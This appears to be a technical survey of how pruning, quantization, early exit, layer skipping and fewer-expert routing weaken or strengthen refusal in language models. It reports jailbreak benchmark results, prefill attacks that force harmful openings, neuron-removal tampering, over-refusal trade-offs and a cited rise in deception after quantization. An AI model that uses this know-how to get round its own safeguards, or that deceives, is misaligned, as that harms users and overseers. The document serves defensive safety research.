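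| Model | Rise in perplexity, half the weights removed | Stereotyped answers: original | Half removed | 70% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 46.5% | 6.5% | 6.5% | 33.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 3.5% | 28.2% | 51.9% | 40.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 27.6% | 14.9% | 14.4% | 38.1% |

After pruning removed half the weights, the model whose perplexity rose least was the only one that became more stereotyped. Gemma's perplexity rose much more, but its answers hardly changed. A developer who released the pruned model with the smallest rise in perplexity would therefore have released the one that had become more stereotyped.

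Random guessing would produce stereotyped answers 33.3% of the time. With 70% of its weights pruned, Gemma had probably lost the ability to recognise that the answer was unknown and was close to guessing. With 50% pruned, Mistral gave stereotyped answers well over 33.3% of the time, so pruning had made it favour stereotypes.

Rath and Maliakkal argue that a better pruning rule is more dangerous because it preserves fluent language while behaviour deteriorates. Random removal ruined the models' language, which any user would notice. However, their argument fits only Mistral at 50% pruning. For Gemma at the same level, Wanda left the rate at 6.5% while random removal raised it to about 33%, so the better rule was also much safer.

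### Why quantization usually does less harm

Quantization removes no weights, so it is less likely than pruning to erase a function that calibration text seldom uses. In UNICOMP, quantized models' refusal of misuse was 97 to 102% of the original's. GPTQ's low safety scores come almost entirely from the doubtful jailbreak test.

Chhabra and Khalili link the loss of safety in pruned models to movement of the refusal direction. The most effective direction stayed at the same layer and token position as in the original model in all four quantized models they examined, but it moved in four of five pruned models. However, their own results fit this explanation poorly. In Llama-3 calibrated on harmless text, the direction didn't move, yet that model was less safe than the version calibrated on refusals, in which the direction moved by a layer.

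*Jagged Robustness* (2026) reports that 4-bit quantization significantly raised a model's rate of deception and made it fulfil more unsafe requests, although it scored highly on one test of instruction following. Deception was more sensitive to quantization than refusal was, and the behaviours deteriorated independently of one another.

Kaya found that the loss of general ability in 4-bit models did not explain the changes in refusal. A model that complies with fewer jailbreaks is also not necessarily safer. A 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer, but it also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. It may have become more likely to refuse requests in that style rather than better at recognising harm.

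### Pruning that makes models refuse more

In *Pruning for Protection*, Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024) gave early evidence that removing weights can also strengthen refusal. They applied Wanda to the attention layers of three chat models and tested them on 225 harmful tasks, each combined with ten jailbreak templates. Removing 20% of the attention weights raised Llama-2's refusal rate by 8.5% on average, but removing 30% made it refuse less often than the unpruned model. Vicuna also improved, but Mistral, the least safe of the three before pruning, did not.

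They suggest that light pruning acts as regularisation, which makes a model rely less on incidental details. The pruned models paid less attention to the story around a harmful request and more to the request itself. Llama-2's general ability barely changed, with its score on the MMLU exam falling from 48.3% to 47.5%, so its refusals weren't caused by a failure to understand the tasks. However, their benchmarks don't measure over-refusal, so a model that had become more cautious in general would produce the same results.

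The improvement was also small or inconsistent on other tests. Of 5,720 prompts from another collection, the original Llama-2 refused 5,699 and the version with 20% removed refused 5,706. In a test with an automated attack, the version with 30% removed resisted all ten attempts, while the original and the versions with 20% and 40% removed each resisted six. With only ten attempts per version, this pattern could easily be due to chance.

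Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, set out to remove the weights behind harmful replies. They collected safe and unsafe replies from the model itself, calculated a Wanda score for each weight on both sets, and divided one by the other:

$$I_{ij} = \frac{|W_{ij}|\,\lVert X_j\rVert_{\text{unsafe}}}{|W_{ij}|\,\lVert X_j\rVert_{\text{safe}} + \epsilon}$$

The constant $\epsilon$ is tiny and only prevents division by zero, so the weight's size nearly cancels out. The ratio therefore depends mainly on whether the weight's input is more active during unsafe replies than safe ones. The method removes the weights with the highest ratios, a few at a time, until about 3% of the model is gone.

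Pruning can make a model more or less safe, depending on which weights it removes. Wanda removed the weight of 0.8 in the earlier example because its input was close to zero on web text. If that input has an activation of 3.0 when the model refuses a request and 0.1 when it gives a harmful answer, the weight scores $0.8 \times 3.0 = 2.4$ on the refusal and $0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.08$ on the harmful answer. The ratio is $0.08/2.4 \approx 0.03$, so Si and colleagues' method would keep the weight. Both methods use nearly the same score, but Wanda removes the weights that score lowest on web text, while Si and colleagues' method removes those with the highest ratio of harmful-answer score to refusal score.

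The table shows the results before and after pruning. Answer quality is a score out of 10.

| Model | Unsafe responses | Over-refusal | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 22.8% → 1.2% | 22.7% → 46.0% | 8.07 → 7.13 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 24.2% → 4.3% | 17.7% → 25.3% | 8.78 → 7.67 |
| Mistral-Small (23B) | 15.8% → 3.8% | 16.3% → 24.3% | 8.90 → 8.06 |

All three models became much safer, but they also refused more harmless requests and gave worse answers. For Mistral-7B, these drawbacks seem too large for most uses. The trade-off was better in the larger models. The method is a way to improve safety rather than a form of compression, because it didn't make the models noticeably faster.

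Pruning weights tied to harmful output probably makes a model refuse more often only if it has already learned to refuse. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that removing these weights made aligned models refuse more often and models without alignment training refuse less often. Some aligned models still produced less harmful output after the researchers disabled refusal, so pruning had apparently also weakened their ability to produce harmful text.

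### Protecting refusal while the model runs

Dynamic pruning chooses which parts of the model to skip for each batch of inputs. In probe pruning, the model processes a few tokens to estimate which channels (individual inputs to a layer's weights) matter for the batch, then skips the least important ones. Probe pruning uses no training loss and leaves the full model intact.

*Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (Patel, Gervacio and colleagues, 2025) adds a safeguard for harmful prompts. The method records in advance how active each channel is on harmful and harmless prompts. If the activity on a new batch looks more like the harmful pattern, it reserves the channels most active on harmful prompts and chooses the other channels to keep by the usual score. (The published formula reverses this comparison, although the description is clear.) At a pruning ratio of 0.3 and the default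 settings, a layer with 1,000 channels keeps 700, of which 300 are reserved.

At that ratio, Llama-2-7B refused 57% of test prompts with the safeguard, 38% with ordinary probe pruning and 32% with random pruning. Ordinary probe pruning preserved refusal only slightly better than random pruning, even though it chooses channels for each batch. A harmful prompt may activate the channels needed for refusal without those channels getting the highest general scores. The safeguard also raised refusal in Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-3-12B, although the relative gain over probe pruning was only 13% in Gemma.

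A method that reserves channels for harmful prompts could also make the model refuse harmless ones. To check this, Patel and colleagues measured how often the pruned models made the same decisions as the originals. For Llama-2, agreement was 74% with the safeguard and 62% without it, so the extra refusals were mostly ones the original model would also have given. Some figures for these comparisons differ between the paper's text and its table, but both sets favour the safeguard. Even with the safeguard, pruning at this ratio changed about a quarter of Llama-2's decisions.

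### Whether a sparsity penalty does harm by itself

No published study appears to separate a sparsity penalty's effect on refusal from the effect of removing components. Experiments with Wanda show the effect of removal without a penalty. Methods with learned masks train the weights and remove components at the same time, and researchers usually evaluate them on language modelling and general ability.

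Measuring refusal just before the final removal would not separate the two effects, because by then most of the rejected components have masks close to zero and the model is already running without them. A better test would record which components the penalty removed, remove the same ones from the original model in one step, and then train the rest on the same text. If both models refused equally often, the penalty would have done no harm beyond its choice of components. Repeating the test with harmful requests and refusals in the training text would show whether the choice of components depends on the data, as the penalty's gradient suggests it should.

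Two defences against deliberate tampering show that disabling parts of a model during training need not weaken refusal. *Mask2Shield* (2026) switches off neurons associated with safety during training and adds a loss that trains the model to refuse without them. When the researchers later removed such neurons, the original models complied with between 80 and 279 of 313 harmful prompts, depending on the model, and the retrained models complied with between 1 and 44. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) gradually remove safety-critical neurons during fine-tuning and use preference optimisation to rebuild refusal in the rest of the network. This also made the models much more robust to pruning. Both methods include refusals in the training objective, unlike the usual combination of a sparsity penalty and a language-modelling loss.

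## Early exits and skipped computation: which steps refusal needs

Unlike pruning, early exit and layer skipping keep the whole model. Developers prepare models for them with auxiliary losses that either train intermediate layers to predict tokens or add a penalty for each layer applied to a token. If refusal depends on skipped layers, the model may answer a harmful request that it would have refused at full depth.

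### Training intermediate layers to predict

Each layer of a language model updates a token's activation, and an output head turns the last layer's activation into probabilities for the next token. An early exit applies an output head to an earlier layer's activation and skips the later layers. This works badly in an ordinary model because its output head was trained only on the last layer's activations. *LayerSkip* (Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) measured Llama 2 7B's perplexity on Wikipedia text as 4.32 after all 32 layers and 1,900 after the first 16.

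An early-exit loss adds up the prediction losses of all the exits:

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i L_i, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i = 1$$

Here $L_i$ is the cross-entropy of the prediction after layer $i$, and $w_i$ is its weight. *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) made each weight proportional to the layer's number. With eight layers, the layer numbers add up to 36, so the last layer gets a weight of 8/36 (22%) and the first gets 1/36 (3%).

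LayerSkip combines an early-exit loss with layer dropout, which skips layers at random during training so that the model relies less on the later ones. For Llama 2, the chance of skipping a layer rose from zero at the first layer to 10% at the last. The 7B model's perplexity at layer 16 was 8.12 after this training, compared with 1,900 without it.

The exits share most of their parameters, so their losses can conflict. *Deep Feature Surgery* (2024) calls gradient conflict the major cause of lost accuracy in classifiers with several exits. Elhoushi and colleagues found that applying the loss to every layer at every training step made the last layer less accurate, so they applied it to different layers in turn. When they fine-tuned a small Llama model to parse commands, their method raised accuracy at the middle layer from 0 to 77% but still lowered it at the last layer by 3%.

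An early-exit loss could therefore weaken refusal even in a model that runs all its layers, but neither team tested this. It may do less harm than a load-balancing loss, because every term in it depends on the text of the reply. If the training data contains refusals, the loss trains every exit to refuse.

The exits may not learn this if safety training covers only the full model. The closest evidence comes from recurrent-depth models, which can stop after any loop through their layers. The Ouro models learned to do so with a loss that *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) gives as

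$$L = \sum_t p_t L_t - \beta H(p)$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of stopping after loop $t$, $L_t$ is the prediction loss at that point, and $H(p)$ is the entropy of the stopping probabilities. The entropy term rewards the model for spreading its exits over all the loops, so each loop learns to predict text.

According to Azizi and colleagues, safety training took place at only one depth, and its effect did not carry over when the model ran fewer loops. When Ouro-2.6B-Thinking ran a single loop, 96.2% of its answers were still fluent, but the share of harmful requests it helped with rose from 3.5% to 34.4%. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) also found that Ouro models became safer with more loops. An early-exit loss can evidently make a model's answers fluent at early exits without making the model refuse harmful requests there.

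### When a confident prediction ends the computation

A model with several exits needs a rule for when to stop. Schuster and colleagues' model computes a confidence score after each layer and stops when the score reaches a threshold. Of the scores they tested, the gap between the two highest token probabilities worked best.

Suppose the threshold is 0.7. After layer 20 of 32, a model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.85 as the first word of its reply to a harmful request, and "I" a probability of 0.10. The gap of 0.75 exceeds the threshold, so the model skips the remaining 12 layers and writes "Sure". Those layers might have made "I" more likely, as the start of "I cannot help with that". The rest of the reply continues from "Sure".

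Predictions do sometimes change this late. In one example from Elhoushi and colleagues, Llama 1 7B was completing code, and its top prediction for one token was "range" as early as layer 7. The prediction changed between layers 22 and 26 before returning to "range". Exiting at layer 24 could therefore have given a wrong token, even though exiting at layer 7 would have given the right one. This is a single example from ordinary code, so it doesn't show how often this happens to refusals.

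Schuster and colleagues choose the threshold so that, with 95% probability, the average difference between the early-exit output and the full model's output stays below a chosen limit. The difference for any one prompt lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the limit is 0.1 and one prompt in 1,000 is harmful. If every refusal turned into a completely different reply, the average would rise by only 0.001, so the guarantee could still hold. To make it cover refusal, a developer would have to apply it to a separate set of harmful prompts.

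One refinement may help refusal by accident. An error early in the output can affect every token after it, so Schuster and colleagues make the threshold stricter at the start:

$$\lambda_t = 0.9\,\lambda + 0.1\,e^{-\tau t/N}$$

Here $t$ is the token's position and $N$ is the maximum length of the output. With $\lambda = 0.8$ and $\tau = 4$, the threshold falls from 0.82 at the first token to 0.72 at the last. In the example above, the gap of 0.75 would no longer be large enough for the model to exit early at the first word.

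LayerSkip always exits at the same layer, with no confidence threshold. The early layers draft several tokens, which the remaining layers can then check all at once. At the first disagreement, LayerSkip uses the full model's token and discards the rest of the draft. This made generation up to 2.16 times as fast. Since every token kept matches the full model's choice, a request that the full model would refuse still gets a refusal. A looser check removes this protection, and *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that relaxed checking of drafts worsens performance on security-critical tasks.

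### Learning which layers to skip

A model can also skip some layers and still run later ones. *Adaptive Layer-skipping in Pre-trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and Yan, 2025) does this with FlexiDepth, a system built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. FlexiDepth freezes the original weights and adds a router to each of the last 16 layers. The router gives each token a gate value between 0 and 1. Tokens with high values go through the layer, and the others go through an adapter, a much smaller network that replaces part of the layer's work.

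Training minimises the language-modelling loss plus a penalty on computation:

$$L = L_{\text{LM}} + \alpha\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\sum_{l} g_{t,l}\Big)^2$$

where $g_{t,l}$ is the gate value of token $t$ at layer $l$ and $T$ is the number of tokens. A token that uses all 16 optional layers with gates close to 1 contributes about 256 to the average, and one that uses eight contributes about 64. With Luo and colleagues' weight of 0.001, these become 0.256 and 0.064. For a given token, the penalty pushes all the gates down equally, whatever the layers do. As with a sparsity penalty, only the language-modelling loss can protect a layer needed for refusal, and only if the training text includes prompts that call for one.

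FlexiDepth kept 100.7% of the original model's average score on six ordinary benchmarks while skipping eight of 32 layers. It used about 22 layers per token to copy a paragraph and 30 to continue one. It also used fewer layers for fixed phrases than for tokens that were harder to predict. A stock refusal is a fixed phrase once it has begun, but its first word may be much harder to predict.

Skipping layers hasn't yet saved time. *Average-Depth Variable Execution via Request-Local Token Routing* (2026) reports that FlexiDepth took 4.42 milliseconds per token when it skipped layers and 4.34 when it ran them all, because routing itself takes time. The paper also shows that later training can disturb a learned skipping pattern. Another system, SkipGPT, ran 81% of its modules before fine-tuning and 97% afterwards, because fine-tuning changed the activations that reached its frozen router. Safety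 training after the router's training could also change which layers run.

### Harmful requests under layer skipping

In *SafeDepth*, Li and Harris (2026) tested FlexiDepth and a similar system, DiffSkip, on harmful requests, and trained a safer system, also called SafeDepth. All three use Llama-3-8B-Instruct with its original weights frozen. The first five rows of the table give unsafe-response rates, and the last two give over-refusal.

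| Test | Full model | FlexiDepth | DiffSkip | SafeDepth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 8.33% | 41.67% | 31.25% | 30.21% |
| HarmBench | 3.77% | 11.95% | 11.95% | 5.72% |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | 9.00% | 55.44% | 45.56% | 25.25% |
| JailbreakBench attacks | 4.50% | 41.00% | 34.50% | 21.00% |
| StrongREJECT | 0.32% | 1.60% | 2.24% | 0.92% |
| Harmless WildJailbreak prompts | 21.88% | 5.47% | 7.81% | 8.59% |
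| XSTest | 4.40% | 12.00% | 12.00% | 4.00% |

FlexiDepth still refused nearly all the plain requests in StrongREJECT, but it answered about half of the requests with human-written jailbreaks. It also refused more of the harmless requests in XSTest than the full model did, so it had not become more likely to answer requests of every kind. It improved on harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak, refusing far fewer of them than the full model.

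SafeDepth can skip any of the 32 layers. Its training has three steps:

1. Each adapter learns to reproduce the output of the layer it replaces.
2. The router and adapters train together on general instructions. The loss combines cross-entropy, a distillation term that compares the outputs with those of the full model, and a penalty on the average probability of running a layer.
3. The router alone trains on feedback about whether complete replies are safe.

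The last step is difficult because you can't tell from an unsafe reply which skipping decision caused it. Li and Harris therefore take a harmful request that the model answers, change the decision at one layer for every token of the prompt, and generate the reply again. If the new reply is safe, they test individual tokens at that layer. If no single change works, they try combinations. They test changes in both directions, so the router may learn to run a layer or to skip one. They use harmless requests as controls to detect new refusals.

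The router then learns to rank the successful changes $\mathcal{P}$ above the rest of the tested changes $\mathcal{C}$. For one request, with $S(G)$ as the router's score for change $G$, the loss is

$$L = -\ln \frac{\sum_{G \in \mathcal{P}} e^{S(G)}}{\sum_{G \in \mathcal{C}} e^{S(G)}}$$

Suppose three candidates have equal scores and only the first produced a safe reply. The loss is $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$, and it falls to about 0.095 if the router raises the first score by 3. A second term preserves the decisions that already give safe and useful replies.

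Before this last step, the model had trained to match the full model's outputs on general text, but its unsafe-response rate on WildJailbreak was still 46.80%. After the step, the rate was 30.21%. The two rates may come from different sets of prompts, because the first is consistent with a test of 250 prompts and the second with a test of 96. Over-refusal on XSTest also fell, from 15.2% to 4.0%, and that comparison does not have this problem.

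SafeDepth's advantage over FlexiDepth is largest on the human-written jailbreaks from HarmBench, which were not in its training data. On WildJailbreak, however, its unsafe-response rate is 3.6 times the full model's, and it responds unsafely to only about one fewer prompt than DiffSkip. It also lost general knowledge, scoring 58.79% on MMLU, compared with 66.95% for the full model and 65.52% for FlexiDepth.

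How much computation SafeDepth saves depends on the requests. On school mathematics, it used 29.7% less than the full model, and accuracy fell from 70.36% to 66.64%. On the harmful WildJailbreak prompts, it used 35% more, because its replies averaged 252 tokens instead of 123. Refusals are short, so when a model answers harmful requests instead, the longer replies can cancel its savings per token.

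### Whether skipping or the training data caused the harm

FlexiDepth's training did not change Llama's original weights, so it can't have erased refusals from them. To test whether the damage was reversible, Li and Harris made FlexiDepth run all the layers it would have skipped, either while it read the prompt, while it wrote the reply, or during both.

| Layers that FlexiDepth runs | WildJailbreak, unsafe | HarmBench, unsafe | XSTest, over-refusal |
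|---|---|---|---|
| Its own choice | 41.67% | 11.9% | 12.0% |
| All layers for the prompt | 9.6% | 5.0% | 27.6% |
| All layers for the reply | 36.4% | 13.2% | 4.8% |
| All layers for both | 7.6% | 5.0% | 7.2% |

With every layer running, the unsafe-response rate on WildJailbreak was close to the full model's 8.33%. Here too, the 41.67% seems to come from a smaller set of prompts than the other rates, but that probably doesn't explain such a large difference. The harm therefore came from skipping layers and replacing them with adapters. Most of it arose while the model read the prompt, though restoring the skipped layers only for that stage caused much more over-refusal.

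The training data could still have contributed, because it influenced which layers the router skipped and what the adapters learned. Luo and colleagues trained the router and adapters on Tulu-v2, a collection of general instructions. They compared FlexiDepth with a Llama model fine-tuned in the ordinary way on the same data, but only on mathematics and coding tasks. Repeating this comparison with harmful requests would show how much the data alone weakens refusal. Another useful test would be to add jailbreak prompts and refusals to FlexiDepth's training data while leaving the computation penalty unchanged.

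### Why more layers do not always help

In Li and Harris's tests of FlexiDepth, safety depended on which skipped layer was restored and when, not just on running more computation. They restored one layer at a time on a set of prompts where the model's unsafe-response rate was 50.0%. Restoring layer 18 or layer 20 while the model read the prompt reduced the rate to 21.9%. Restoring layer 23 reduced it only to 46.9%, restoring layer 32 made no difference, and restoring some layers made the model less safe. Restoring layer 18 only while the model wrote its reply had no effect.

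The model seems to encode whether a prompt is harmful before the layers that FlexiDepth can skip. A probe on the activations at layer 16, the last layer that always runs, separated harmful from harmless prompts with a score of 0.946, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 received a harmful answer even though a probe at layer 20 still classified them as harmful. Azizi and colleagues also found that harmful requests could be detected early in a recurrent-depth model, where a classifier scored 0.960 after one loop and 0.982 at full depth.

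Later layers apparently help turn this recognition into a refusal. *HARC* (2026) found that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B differ most in the late layers, which fits this account. But few refusals depend on any single layer. When Li and Harris skipped one later layer at a time, six refusals turned into harmful answers and 170 stayed the same. FlexiDepth skips several layers at once, which may explain why it does much more damage.

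Experiments on weights suggest that refusal depends on earlier layers. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied weights from two safety-trained models into matching models without that training. Feed-forward weights, which process each token separately, transferred far more refusal than attention weights, which combine information from different tokens. In one pair, the model refused 27 of 30 harmful prompts after receiving the feed-forward weights and 10 after receiving the attention weights. Zong and colleagues then added blocks of four layers, each time choosing the block that increased refusal most. Layers 8 to 11 were chosen first in all six searches.

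FlexiDepth never skips those layers, yet it lost much of its resistance to jailbreaks. Both findings can hold if safety training makes its largest changes around layers 8 to 11 while later layers, trained for many purposes, are still needed to carry the result forward. The two findings come from different models, though, and Zong and colleagues ran their main tests on at most 30 harmful prompts each, then checked the patterns on a set of 100. They also found that in five of the six searches, adding more safety-trained blocks could reduce refusal. So a layer's effect depends on which other layers are present, whether a developer is copying weights or a model is skipping layers.

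### Safety training and the first tokens

The first few tokens of a reply can decide whether the model refuses. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-trained versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with their base models. The researchers gave both versions harmful requests followed by harmful answers and measured the KL divergence between the two versions' predictions at each token. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later, which means that safety training had mostly changed how a reply begins.

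The opening words of a reply had a large effect even without safety training. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests, but to only 2.1% when its reply had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". When safety-trained models' replies began with enough tokens of a harmful answer, their unsafe-response rates rose from near zero to over 50%.

Qi and colleagues attribute this to the safety training data. People who write example refusals rarely begin with a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets little training in recovering from one. The model may still detect the harm later. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that signs of harmfulness in the activations grow clearer as a harmful answer continues. Researchers read these activations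 at inserted copies of the markers that normally open a model's turn.

This concentration helps explain the results of the layer-skipping experiments. A model produces the first token of its reply from the activation at the last token of the prompt. When Li and Harris restored all the layers for the prompt, they therefore also restored the computation that produces this first token. Restoring the layers only for the reply came too late to affect it.

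### Running fewer experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, an operator can save computation by running fewer experts for each token. *SafeStart* (Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) tested this on nine models. The operator makes this change when serving a finished model, without any training or auxiliary loss, so neither forgetting nor a gradient conflict can explain the results.

They kept about two thirds of the experts that each model normally selects, a setting that earlier work recommended because accuracy stays high. They then gave the models 472 harmful requests, either plainly or inside jailbreak prompts. Under a jailbreak that forbids apologies and disclaimers, the unsafe-response rate rose significantly in three models, by 18.4 points in Qwen1.5-MoE, 9.5 in OLMoE and 6.6 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Accuracy on MMLU fell by at most 1.8 points.

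Two other models, Moonlight and Qwen3-30B-A3B, became safer by 5.3 and 4.2 points. The type of prompt also mattered, since the rate for Qwen1.5-MoE did not change on plain requests. Human annotators confirmed that the rate rose for Qwen1.5-MoE, by 13.6 points when counting only clearly harmful replies. They found a rise of 2.5 points for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which could be due to chance.

The loss of general ability doesn't explain the rise in unsafe responses. A 4-bit version of Qwen1.5-MoE lost more accuracy than the version with fewer experts, but its unsafe-response rate was 8.5 points lower than the original's.

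The way the models weight their experts is part of the explanation. Suppose a router gives its four chosen experts weights of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Dropping the last expert lowers the total from 0.7 to 0.6, so the experts contribute less to the layer's output unless the model rescales the remaining weights. All five models that don't rescale became significantly less safe under the jailbreak at some number of experts. Of the four that do, only Qwen3 became less safe, and only with two of its eight experts, when its accuracy also collapsed.

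Potraghloo and colleagues then separated the two effects in the three affected models. Reducing the total weight without removing any expert made all three less safe, while removing experts but keeping the total weight the same made only Qwen1.5-MoE less safe. The harm may therefore come more from weakening the experts' combined output than from losing safety-critical experts.

Of the 101 Qwen1.5-MoE replies that became harmful, 92 differed from the original at the first token. Using fewer experts only for the prompt and the first token reproduced 91% of the rise in harmful replies in Qwen1.5-MoE and 62% in OLMoE. Using fewer experts also shifted the activation at the last prompt token along the refusal direction, towards its value for harmless requests. Undoing this shift removed 97% of the first-token effect in Qwen1.5-MoE and 71% in OLMoE, while shifts in random directions did not.

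Their remedy, SafeStart, runs all the usual experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the reply, then runs fewer. The table gives the change in the unsafe-response rate under the same jailbreak, in percentage points. The new requests are 889 requests that Potraghloo and colleagues did not use to design the method.

| Model | Fewer experts | SafeStart | Fewer experts, new requests | SafeStart, new requests |
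|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | +18.4 | −0.6 | +21.4 | +0.6 |
| OLMoE | +9.5 | +1.3 | +10.3 | +0.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | +6.6 | +0.6 | +5.8 | +2.6 |

SafeStart removed most of the harm, though only about half of it for DeepSeek-V2-Lite on the new requests. It sacrifices little speed because most tokens come after the first eight. Using fewer experts for the whole reply made the models 15 to 28% faster when serving eight requests at once, and SafeStart kept at least 85% of that gain. With 128 requests at once, using fewer experts made four of the six timed models at most 5% faster, so operators of busy services have little reason to risk weakening refusal.

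SafeStart works less well when a jailbreak delays the decision to refuse past the first eight tokens. When a prompt dictated the opening words of the reply, another model, Ling-lite, gave unsafe responses more often, with the rate rising by 12.5 points under SafeStart and by 6.8 points with fewer experts throughout. In DeepSeek-MoE-16B, which became less safe only after losing more experts, the first token did not account for the rise in unsafe responses.

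Eight tokens may also be too few for models with different safety training. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged form of preference training made harmful text less likely throughout the reply. The paper's measure of this effect averaged 9.0 between tokens 20 and 100, compared with 3.3 after standard preference training. If later tokens help such a model recover from a harmful opening, they may need full computation too, which would reduce the savings.

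## Ways to train for efficiency and safety together

Some remedies apply to only one family of efficiency losses. RASA, MESA and SafeMoE act on routing, alignment-aware pruning affects which channels are pruned, and SafeDepth and SafeStart address skipped computation. More general methods treat efficiency and refusal as two objectives for the same parameters. Researchers have mostly tested these methods on ordinary fine-tuning, often with harmful examples in the data. Such examples probably oppose refusal more directly than an efficiency loss does, so the tests are demanding, but they don't measure how well the methods work in efficiency training.

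### Weighted sums

The simplest method adds a safety loss to the total:

$$L = L_{\text{main}} + \lambda L_{\text{eff}} + \rho L_{\text{safe}}$$

Here $L_{\text{safe}}$ is usually the cross-entropy on refusals of harmful prompts, and $\rho$ is its weight. A change that raises the safety loss by 0.1 still lowers the total loss if it lowers the other terms by more than $0.1\rho$. A fixed weight therefore penalises damage to refusal but sets no limit on it.

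The safety loss is also an average, so it can hide failures on a few prompts. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, give a short proof of this. Suppose a developer lets the average safety loss rise by up to 0.05 nats. If the loss rises by 1.2 nats on 4% of harmful prompts and stays the same on the rest, the average rises by only 0.048 nats, even though the probability of the intended refusal falls by 70% on the affected prompts.

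A weight that works in one training run can fail in another. In *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) compared their method, SafeGrad, with simply mixing 100 safety examples into a user's 1,000 training examples. With mixing, Gemma-3-4B gave unsafe responses to 3.1% of harmful prompts when 5% of the user's examples were harmful, but to 37.5% when 25% were.

Training only for safety can also reduce both general ability and the robustness of safety. Shang and colleagues distilled a safer model into Llama-3.2-3B with a weighted sum of a safety loss and a loss that preserves general ability. Dropping the second loss lowered average accuracy from 51.10% to 47.35%. It also made the rise in the unsafe-response rate, their measure of robustness, grow from 9.87 to 13.49 points. Of the weights they tried, 0.7 on the safety loss made safety most robust.

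### Training under a ceiling

Constrained training replaces the fixed weight with a limit. If $U$ is the unsafe-response rate and $c$ is the highest acceptable rate, the aim is to minimise $L_{\text{main}} + \lambda L_{\text{eff}}$ while keeping $U \le c$. The usual method adds the excess to the loss and adjusts its weight, the multiplier $\mu$, during training:

$$L = L_{\text{main}} + \lambda L_{\text{eff}} + \mu\,(U - c), \qquad \mu \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \mu + s\,(U - c)\big)$$

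Suppose the ceiling is 2% and the step $s$ is 10. While the model answers 6% of harmful requests, each update raises the multiplier by 0.4, so the pressure to refuse keeps growing. Once the rate falls to 1%, each update lowers the multiplier by 0.1, and the efficiency loss gains relative weight. Because $U$ is a count of replies, it has no useful gradient, so training needs a smooth substitute, such as the safety loss or a harm score from another model.

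*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes this as the standard approach to constrained reinforcement learning from human feedback, with one multiplier per constraint. A developer can therefore add a second constraint to limit over-refusal.

Setting a ceiling during training doesn't guarantee that the model will stay below it. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) uses multipliers to avoid tuning weights by hand, but warns that training may not meet the limits exactly. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) instead uses a fixed penalty that applies only above the ceiling. This ceiling limits average harm, so responses to individual prompts can exceed it.

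Entesari and Fazlyab try to limit the share of damaged prompts. At most 5% of the safety examples may have a loss more than 0.1 nats above the original model's. This share has no useful gradient either, so they use an upper bound that does. If $\Delta_i$ is the rise in loss on example $i$, their constraint is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\big(1 + 10\,(\Delta_i - 0.1),\; 0\big) \le 0.05$$

The first expression in the maximum simplifies to $10\Delta_i$, so with these settings the constraint limits the average rise to 0.005 nats, counting improvements as zero. This is still much stricter than limiting an ordinary average, because improvements on easy prompts can't offset damage elsewhere.

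### Gradient projection

Projection changes the training step instead of the loss. Suppose the safety gradient is $(1, 0)$ and the efficiency gradient is $(-1, 2)$. Their dot product is −1, so they conflict. Their sum is $(0, 2)$, which has a dot product of zero with the safety gradient, so a step against it makes no first-order progress on safety. Projection removes the part of the efficiency gradient that opposes the safety gradient:

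$$g'_{\text{eff}} = g_{\text{eff}} - \frac{g_{\text{eff}} \cdot g_s}{\lVert g_s \rVert^2}\, g_s = (-1, 2) + (1, 0) = (0, 2)$$

The new sum is $(1, 2)$. Its dot product with the safety gradient is 1, so the step now lowers the safety loss. The dot product with the efficiency gradient falls from 4 to 3, so the step makes less progress on efficiency.

SafeGrad applies this rule when harmful examples make up 5–25% of a user's data. Gemma-3-4B's average unsafe-response rate was 49.4% after plain fine-tuning, 22.8% with safety examples mixed in, and 4.0% with SafeGrad. Accuracy on the user's task fell only from 94.3% to 93.7%.

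Projection may explain only part of SafeGrad's advantage over mixing. SafeGrad uses a separate batch of safety examples at every step, whereas mixing makes them about 9% of the data. SafeGrad also trains the model to match the original model's probabilities, rather than a written refusal, on harmful prompts. When a fifth of the user's data was harmful, the unsafe-response rate was 32.7% with mixing, 11.7% with SafeGrad trained on written refusals, and 4.4% with the full method.

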